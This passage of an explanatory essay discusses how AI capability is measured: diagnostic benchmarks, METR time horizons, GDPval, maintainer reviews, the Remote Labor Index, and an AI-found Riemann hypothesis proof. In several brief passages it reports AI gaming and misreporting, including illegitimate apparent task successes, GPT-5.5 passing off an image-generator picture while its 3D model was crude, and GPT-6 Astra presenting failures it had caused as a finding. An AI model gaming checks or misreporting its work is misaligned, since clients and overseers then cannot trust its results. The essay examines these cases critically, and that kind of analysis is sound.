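Part of such a gap can come from the marking, because a list can be wrong in more ways than a single answer. Suppose a patient with chest pain had a heart attack, and the answer key lists four possibilities: a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, a torn aorta and inflammation around the heart. A model names the first three. It passes if the list only has to include the true disease, gets 75% if each possibility is worth a quarter of the marks, and fails if the list has to match the key exactly.

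The choice of summary score matters as well. Rao and colleagues combined five parts of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests, into a score based on the area of a polygon. If the five results are distances along evenly spaced spokes, joining their ends makes a pentagon, and the score is its area as a share of a perfect model's. Take a model that gets 90% on four parts and 20% on the fifth. Its average is 76%. To find the area score, multiply each result by the next one round the pentagon and average the five products:

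(3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.56.

A model with 90% on every part would score 0.81, so one bad result lowers the area score by 25 points but the ordinary average by only 14. The area score is also lower than the average for every model, even one that is equally good at everything. An area score of 0.56 therefore doesn't mean that the model was right 56% of the time.

Rao's result and Microsoft's are compatible, because Microsoft scored only the final diagnosis, and MAI-DxO could have done well even with poor lists of possible diagnoses. But its lists can't have been useless, because the gatekeeper releases a decisive test result only to a doctor or AI that orders the test. One of MAI-DxO's five roles also argues against settling on a diagnosis too early, which is meant to prevent the fault that Rao's team found.

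### Why success on hard cases can mean more false alarms

None of the journal's cases in Microsoft's test involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have it. The emergency cases don't show this either, because they come from patients admitted to a hospital, who were much more ill than most people who see a doctor or consult a chatbot.

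Three quantities determine how many false alarms a diagnostician gives. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the diagnostician identifies. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the diagnostician clears. Prevalence is the share of people seen who have the disease. In this invented example, Cara and Dev are looking for the same serious disease.

| | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
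| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| **1,000 hard cases, 900 with the disease** | | |
| Right answers | 935 | 725 |
| **1,000 ordinary patients, 20 with the disease** | | |
| Right answers | 803 | 945 |
| Cases found | 19 | 14 |
| False alarms | 196 | 49 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 9% | 22% |

Cara is far more accurate on the hard cases, where almost everyone has the disease and sensitivity matters most. Among ordinary patients, 980 out of 1,000 don't have it. Cara wrongly warns 20% of those 980 (196 people), while Dev wrongly warns 5% (49 people). Neither's skill changes between the two groups, but Cara gives more right answers than Dev only where more than 37.5% of patients have the disease.

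Cara may still be the better choice for ordinary patients. She finds five more cases than Dev but raises 147 more false alarms, about 29 for each extra case. Her extra warnings are worth having if missing the disease is more than about 29 times as bad as a false alarm. That could well be true of a brain haemorrhage, but it is much less likely for a slow-growing disease that doctors can confirm only with a risky operation.

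The sensitivity and specificity of MAI-DxO in ordinary practice are unknown, so it could resemble either of them, or be better than both. The last row of the table gives the figure that matters to a patient whose chatbot suspects a bleed in the brain. If the chatbot were like Cara and bleeds were as common as the disease in the example, the warning would be wrong about 10 times out of 11, but going to hospital could still be the right decision.

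## Judging whether AI builds better than professionals

Building here includes reports, designs and computer chips as well as software. Unlike a diagnosis, which is either right or wrong, a website can pass every test its buyer thought of and still be useless to them. Suppose a chain of gyms orders a new booking website. There are four ways to judge the result, from least to most strict.

1. It passes automatic checks. A test program books a class, cancels the booking and confirms that the place is free again.
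2. Experts think it at least as good as a professional's. A web developer compares the two sites without knowing who made which.
3. The client accepts it. The manager pays for the site and puts it online.
4. It lasts. A year later the site still works, and another developer can add a new gym without breaking anything.

AI systems now do well in blind comparisons of office work, but clients would still reject most of what AI produced in the widest test of freelance projects.

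### Passing automatic checks

AI has an advantage when a machine can measure the result, because it can keep revising until the measurement improves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that Anthropic's Fable model wrote a kernel, a piece of low-level code for a graphics chip, that ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised program in the standard toolkit PyTorch. An earlier Claude model's kernel ran 14.4 times as fast. These results do not show that Fable's kernels are faster than the best human ones, because the comparison was with ordinary optimised code rather than a kernel that a specialist had written by hand.

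The time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress, is also based on automatic checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains how it calculates the measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate changes with task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

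Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR measured it in February 2026 and first reported 14.5 hours, then corrected a calculation error. Newer models are probably well ahead. The horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, and if that pace continued, the best models would now be above 50 hours. METR can't confirm this because its tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

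Opus 4.6 fails half the time on tasks at its 12-hour horizon, whereas the human times come only from successful attempts, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model is as good as an expert on 12-hour tasks. The people were also new to each task, and METR therefore compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might have needed much less time.

The human times are uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) estimated that one possible correction to its model would cut the leading AI systems' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

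### Winning blind comparisons

In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare AI work with a professional's. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and both pieces of work, unlabelled, and ranks them or calls a tie. *GDPval* (2025) reports that the tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and take a professional seven hours on average. The professionals have an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

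In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%. GPT-5.5's score was the highest OpenAI listed, but both models now have successors. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September (EconoTimes, 2026).

Counting ties makes the figure sound more impressive than it is, since a model that tied every time would score 100% without ever beating the professional. But the professionals beat GPT-5.5 in only 15.1% of comparisons, so GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties. This is good evidence that AI can match experienced professionals on office work with clear instructions, and probably do better.

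GDPval is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because its tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* An accountant in GDPval gets the files and a description of the report to write. At work, the accountant might first have to find out which files exist and whether the client wants a different report.

### Getting work accepted

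Most open-source software projects have maintainers who decide whether to merge proposed changes into the official version. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with automatic tests for each one. Most of the fixes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know which fixes came from AI and which from people.

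The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds. METR therefore divided each AI's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the score from automatic tests.

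The study judged the same fixes in two ways, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the gap. The AI got only one attempt, whereas a programmer normally revises a fix after hearing the maintainer's objections, so the study doesn't directly compare AI with programmers. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would usually require. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

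FrontierCode, a more recent test that the AI company Cognition published in June, builds the maintainers' standards into the marking. More than 20 maintainers supplied the tasks and each spent over 40 hours on them, according to AI Beat (2026). Their marking schemes cover whether a change does what it should, whether it breaks anything else and several other qualities. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 53.3% for Astra, 53.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the main version of the test. These are marks for quality, so they don't mean maintainers would merge 53% of the changes.

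Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and web design. Together, the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would consider it at least as good.

The best AI managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the projects because American export controls had interrupted the test, according to ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

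GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but only 6.3% of freelance projects. In both tests, people compared the AI's work with a professional's, so the kind of work must explain much of the difference. GDPval consists largely of documents and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or drawings, which the AI has to make with specialist design software.

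AI's office work can also fall short of an employer's standards. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would mark an employee's. The two best systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that those newer models didn't meet the standard either.

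### Why work that passes a test can still be unacceptable

Clients and maintainers have requirements that they don't write down. Someone who reports a software bug describes what is going wrong, but doesn't usually add that the fix should reuse the project's existing functions, follow its naming conventions and leave unrelated code alone, because the regular contributors already know. Many of the rejections in METR's study were for failing to meet unwritten requirements like these. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of these rejections.

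OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse suitable code and follow established conventions on FrontierCode. Astra still scored no higher than Fable 5. There is no score for Astra without these instructions, so it's hard to tell how much they helped.

Some requirements are hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. It put far too much information in the chart, whereas Epoch AI's designer made a simple one. The designer had presumably learned from the examples what to leave out.

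Automatic tests also cover only part of what the client did write down. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and the tests use orders of £20 and £80. A program that gives free delivery only above £50 passes both tests but wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A test at £50 would catch this mistake, but no practical number of tests can cover every order, browser and payment method.

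An AI may even exploit gaps in how its work is judged. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and provide a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen.

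Someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the bathroom. Judging these projects properly means opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which is difficult for AI judges for the same reason it is for AI workers. The Center for AI Safety found that its AI judge made many mistakes in the AI's favour. After researchers adjusted the judge so that its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help track progress, but it would be a poor guide to whether a client should pay for a project.

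### How small errors add up

A long job gives a builder more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. To reach 90%, the AI would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Checking each step helps enormously. Suppose a check catches nine mistakes out of ten, never rejects correct work and lets the AI try once more. The chance of getting a step right becomes

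0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.9989,

and the chance of finishing the whole job correctly rises from 37% to 90%. The AI is no better at any single step than before.

Retrying works less well when the AI keeps making the same mistake. If the AI will always repeat half of its errors, the chance of success in this example is only 57%. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of working out how software functions without its source code, and 68.7% within four attempts. If each attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, it would have solved 96% within four attempts.

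METR found the same pattern in GPT-5. On tasks near its time horizon, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again could help with only some of its failures. After four failed attempts, a different model or a person might be more useful than a fifth.

Retrying also requires a way to tell which attempt worked. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety had a second AI agent criticise each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The Center says this improved the results. But a critic that can't use the design software properly will miss many of the faults that an AI judge misses.

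An early error can also make a conclusion wrong even if every later step is correct. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then treated these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Compounding doesn't explain all the failures, however. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI systems' success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. The systems still can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a trained musician, but they can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Hours of human work may therefore be a reasonable guide to difficulty in software, as METR assumes, but a poor one elsewhere.

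### An AI-designed chip layout

Physical products are harder to compare because building two versions costs so much. A well-known example is Google's use of AI to arrange the parts of its AI chips. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained an AI to position large blocks of memory on a chip. The positions of these blocks affect the length of the wiring, which in turn affects the chip's speed and power use. The AI placed one block at a time and got a score for the finished layout based on estimated wire length and crowding.

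The researchers reported that the AI's layouts for sections of a Google chip were as good as human engineers' or better. The AI took under six hours, while engineers could take months. Google then used the method to design chips it manufactured.

Other chip researchers disputed the result. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reconstructed parts of the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and tried it on other designs, where a commercial tool and an older search technique generally did better. Google's researchers replied that this test used far less computing power and left out an important stage, in which the AI practises on earlier chips. This objection is serious, but it also means that outsiders need a lot of computing power and suitable practice material to check Google's result.

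The evidence for the AI's speed is stronger than the evidence for the quality of its layouts. The comparison with the engineers used figures that design software calculates before manufacture. The finished chips show that the AI's layouts were good enough to use, but Google would have had to manufacture the same chip with the engineers' layout to show that the AI's was better in use.

Hard technical design is still difficult for general-purpose models. The research firm SemiAnalysis includes chip and hardware design in GDPx, a set of 206 tasks that also covers fields such as law, biology and software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a top overall score of 19.3%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Refusals on safety grounds lowered both scores. The firm chose very difficult tasks to leave room for improvement, and we can't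 tell how a score of 19.3% compares with professionals' ability without knowing how they would do on the same tasks.

### Whether the work lasts

Suppose two versions of the gym website look identical and pass the tests, but one stores the membership price in a single place and the other repeats it in six. The manager would accept either. When the price goes up, a developer has to update all six copies in the second version. With a 5% chance of missing each copy, there is about a one in four chance that the site will show the wrong price somewhere.

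Maintainers who reject untidy code are partly trying to avoid such problems, so their rejections are indirect evidence that some AI-written software would be expensive to maintain. They may be wrong in particular cases, but METR's study can't show whether they were, because the decisions were hypothetical and nobody went on to use the fixes. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also stop once the judges have compared the finished work.

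A direct test could give the same projects to AI systems and professionals, then have other developers make the same changes to both versions six months later. It would measure how long the changes took and how often they broke something. AI systems might do better than maintainers expect, particularly if AI also does the upkeep, since AI can search a large program for every price that needs changing much faster than a person can.

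### When AI is cheaper

METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete. This doesn't always make them cheaper, because failed attempts also cost money. The average project in the Remote Labor Index was worth about $600, and the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If it spent the full amount every time and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, each acceptable result would cost about $950, not including the cost of checking which results were acceptable.

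The true figure is lower, since many projects didn't reach the limit, and a sensible client wouldn't use AI for every kind of project. For example, a client who knew that Fable 5 succeeded on half of data-analysis projects would pay at most $300 for each acceptable one. Much of the saving therefore depends on knowing which tasks the AI can do.

Epoch AI removed basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. It now partly automates the production of its own basic charts, but people still design its more complicated graphics.

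## Telling a solved problem from an understood one

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Other mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day, but none of them could explain why it worked. A proof checker, unlike a software test, goes through every step of the argument, so a proof can be confirmed before anyone understands it.

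### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 become rarer as numbers get larger. A number near t has roughly a 1 in ln(t) chance of being prime, and adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to any number x. Up to a trillion, the estimate is 38,263 too high, out of about 37.6 billion primes. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far off the estimate can ever be. In 1976 the mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error is always less than

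√x × ln(x) / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. At a trillion this comes to about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the primes.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in a different form in 1859, using the zeta function. This function is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + …, which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other points have a real part of ½. A zero with a real part of 0.8 would make the errors in the prime estimate grow roughly like x<sup>0.8</sup>, much faster than √x. Alpöge also proved a generalised version, which gives similar limits on the errors for narrower groups of primes, such as those ending in 7.

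### What people knew and what they understood

Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people had ever written. Alpöge first said that a written version was over 250,000 pages long, but later admitted that this was a joke and the real length was 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At ten minutes a page and eight hours a day, reading 60,000 pages would take almost three and a half years.

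Code that runs without errors can still prove the wrong thing. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
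3. Does it prove that statement, and not an altered one? If a file redefined "prime" so that no number qualified, every claim about all primes would be trivially true.
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step?

On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the whole library compiled and that independently written checkers had accepted the proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that the proof had passed on all four questions. Experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof,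 given standard set theory.

By 21 November, mathematicians had better evidence for the Riemann hypothesis than for most published theorems. But nearly all of them already believed it, so they had learned very little else. Buzzard said that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao (2026) could say only that the proof appeared to use the full power of two large areas of modern number theory.

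Readable accounts began to appear at once. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, using Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write them (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. A reader could therefore see how the last part of the argument worked but had to take the hardest part on trust. Lean had already checked the whole argument, so the gaps were only in the explanation.

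*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide from the same few days, divides the proof into 14 parts and finds the difficulty in the same place. The steps that turn the inequality into a statement about zeros use well-understood methods.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable one about 300,000, which is less than 2% of the original length. The compact edition passed Rubinstein's check the next day. The theorem was already certain, so the gain was having much less to study. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, and the edition meant for people to read is about four times as long as the compact one.

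Rubinstein then wrote an outline of the shortened proof. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in a crowded Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. In under two weeks, specialists had gone from no explanation to a general plan of the argument, though the detailed account for human readers was still unfinished.

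### Where the square root comes from

It is possible to understand one part of the proof without the rest. The argument builds a chain of m linked steps, called theta lifts. Each step adds the same amount to the gain, but the cost of keeping the whole chain under control grows with the square of its length. In a much simplified form, with constants left out and x standing for the part of the cost that doesn't depend on m, this gives

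m × error ≤ x + m².

Dividing by the chain length m gives error ≤ x/m + m. Lengthening the chain reduces the first term but increases the second. The table shows this limit on the error when x is one million. The last column shows what the limit would be if the m² term before division were m³ instead.

| Steps in the chain (m) | Limit if the cost grows as m² | Limit if the cost grows as m³ |
|---|---|---|
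| 10 | 100,010 | 100,100 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100,000,100 |

The best chain has √x steps and limits the error to about 2√x, the size the Riemann hypothesis requires. Alpöge was amazed when Claude proposed a chain of that length. If the penalty grew as m³ instead of m², the best limit would be roughly x<sup>2/3</sup>, and the argument would rule out only zeros with a real part above ⅔. A reader who follows this can explain why the answer is ½ and what would have made it worse, but not why the penalty grows only as m², which is most of the difficulty.

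### A counterexample that is quick to check

The Jacobian conjecture was about when one polynomial map can undo another. For example, one polynomial map takes the point (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another, (x − y², y), takes it back. Every map of this kind has a Jacobian determinant, a formula built from its derivatives that measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space around each point. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

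By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more variables. One can check a counterexample by multiplying out the determinant, confirming that everything cancels except a constant, and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two.

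In a post that month, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Older counterexamples have sometimes come from plain searching. In 1966 two mathematicians disproved a conjecture of Euler's by using a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, and it is clear how they found it.

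The check still left something to digest, as the title of Tao's post suggests. Multiplying out the determinant shows that the terms cancel, but not why, or whether the example is isolated or one of a family. Adding a fourth variable that the map leaves unchanged turns the three-variable counterexample into a four-variable one, and repeating this covers every higher number. There is no similar trick for removing a variable, so the example doesn't settle the case of two variables.

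Solving the Jacobian conjecture was therefore also separate from understanding it, but the gap was much smaller because mathematicians could study the counterexample directly. With the Riemann hypothesis, they first had to find the main argument among millions of lines of code.

### What it takes to understand something

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is true can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can work out the conclusion when given the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. They can also do both in similar cases.

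On 21 November nobody could do even the first of these for the main inequality, because there was no explanation to follow. That included Alpöge, who had steered the search but admitted to little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude used. Claude may have had some of these abilities, but a correct proof isn't enough to establish that. The guides let specialists follow parts of the argument. A student who knows some calculus can follow and repeat the check of the Jacobian counterexample, but would get stuck on the similar case of two variables.

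Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) argues that a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists if they can use it to see roughly what follows without doing exact calculations. For example, anyone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can predict that the pressure in a sealed can will rise over a fire, because the molecules speed up and hit the walls harder. In the same way, someone who knows how the chain of theta lifts works can predict that a less efficient chain would give a weaker theorem. A mathematician with an intelligible account of the Jacobian counterexample could tell which changes to the map would keep the determinant constant without recalculating it.

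For De Regt, a theory's intelligibility depends on the skills of the people using it. The claim "nobody understands this proof" is therefore about particular people at a particular time. Specialists in theta lifts may find the proof intelligible years before other mathematicians do.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch proposes that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld, but a story about a different goddess would have worked just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. Changing that detail would ruin the explanation. The tilt also explains why Australia has summer when Europe has winter.

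The Lean proof mostly fails this test. Changing a symbol at random would probably make Lean reject it, but Sernau's team replaced the whole proof with one less than a fiftieth as long, so most of the original was easy to vary. The explanation must be in whatever survives the rewriting, and a reader of the 17 million lines could not have told which parts those were. Similarly, a random change to one of the Jacobian counterexample's coefficients would almost certainly spoil it, but a change of coordinates turns it into any number of other counterexamples with different coefficients, so the particular numbers can't be the reason it works. Deutsch's test is mainly for theories about the physical world, but it shows why a proof can be exact in every detail and still not be a good explanation.

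### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

Most mathematicians accept that the result settled the question, but some philosophers object to calling it a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable to serve its purpose. Its special value is that people can, in principle, go through it themselves, so they have a reason to believe the result without relying on anyone's word. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code, so people have to trust the software and those who ran it.

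De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already rely on one another outside their own specialities, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. These concessions weaken their case, because a geometer who cites a theorem from number theory usually trusts only the author and a few referees. For the Riemann hypothesis, the same geometer can trust several independent programs and dozens of people who compiled the code on their own machines.

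The opposite view is that a checked formal proof settles whether a theorem is true, and understanding can come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the result and looked forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean check is the strongest available, but thought it would take years to distil the ideas.

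Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that he values consistency and reliability most in mathematics. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, which relied on long computer calculations. After years of review, referees were only 99% certain that it was correct. Hales then led a project to turn it into a formal proof, which removed the remaining doubt.

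A proof that people can share and read can still be wrong. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, mathematicians could rely on it but couldn't read it. That same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians could read this one, but about eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

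Some of this dispute is only about the word "proof". If mathematicians kept it for arguments that people can follow, they would need another name for what Alpöge released, but they would still have to accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing when they say that mathematicians want insight from a proof as well as certainty. But "empty triumph" is too harsh, because knowing that the hypothesis is true is useful even without that insight.

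### What happened to the four-colour dispute

Philosophers had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and used a computer to check them, because checking them by hand would have taken far too long.

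In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what a proof was. Earlier proofs were surveyable, meaning that a person could go through the whole argument, but believing this one meant trusting the result of a computer run, much as a scientist trusts an experiment. The philosopher Paul Teller replied the next year that surveyability helps people check whether something is a proof but isn't part of what makes it one.

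Worry about the reliability of the four colour theorem's computer proof has largely gone. In the 1990s another team found a simpler proof, but it still needed a computer to check 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof with Benjamin Werner's help, and Hales now lists the theorem as one of several standard examples of formalised mathematics. But after fifty years, nobody has found a proof that a person could check without a computer. In 1994 the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy came mainly from people wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts that it was.

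The Riemann hypothesis will probably not stay unexplained for as long as the four-colour theorem. The four-colour proof depends on many separate cases, whereas Alpöge's proof draws on theories that specialists have studied for decades. Sernau's team has already shortened it greatly, and Alpöge expects further simplifications. If several years of work still produced no intelligible outline of the shortened proof's hardest part, that would be a reason to think the four-colour theorem was the better comparison.

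### Tao's pipeline

Thurston judged mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay from August, quotes this and describes five stages that a solution has to go through:

1. **Generation.** Someone finds a proof.
2. **Verification.** People or programs confirm that it is correct.
3. **Exposition.** Someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
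4. **Digestion.** Other mathematicians accept the result and use its ideas in their own work.
5. **A definitive form.** The result enters textbooks in its most natural version, with the right proof, which may be quite different from the original one.

Tao argues that, until recently, counting solved problems was a fair way to measure progress in mathematics because its other goals tended to advance at the same time. People who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which they then taught to others. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas. An AI that solves problems by other means can do so without producing these other benefits. It is not yet clear whether the Riemann proof contains new ideas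 that are useful elsewhere. Williams wrote four days after the release that the proof's length and rough state made this impossible to judge.

Tao ranked three results from 20 November by how well mathematicians had digested them. One was the Riemann proof. In the other two, Alpöge and colleagues had used AI heavily to prove that solutions to the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations, two standard sets of equations for fluid flow, can break down in a finite time.

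| Result | Lean proof | Account for human readers on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | Yes | A readable proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Yes | A rough paper with a clear overall strategy |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | None |

A Lean check can't fill in the last column, and it doesn't always show that what is there is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier Navier–Stokes result from OpenAI, which came with a written proof and a Lean proof. The two did not correspond, so the Lean check was no evidence that the written argument was sound. Similarly, Lean has established the Riemann theorem, but a person would still have to find any mistakes in a guide to the proof.

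AI can also write too smoothly. Tao points out that mathematicians tend to slow down at difficult points, perhaps with an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to concentrate. A polished AI text may treat routine and difficult steps alike. Tao also finds that AI systems often write at length about trivial matters and pass quickly over the most original part of an argument. He expects their writing to improve but thinks digestion will remain slow because it depends on other people.

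Tao's rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. A proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete even if it has passed a formal check. By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when it came out. The rule makes sense for journals, which can wait. It would be harder to defend as a ban on any release, since Rubinstein and others could only begin explaining the proof once they had the code.

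The rule also saves other people time. AI systems can produce proofs faster than mathematicians can understand them, and Tao expects backlogs at every later stage of the pipeline. Signs of one already appeared this autumn. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October, and by mid-November nobody had run Buzzard's two strictest checks on many of them, according to Torres.

### When the answer is enough

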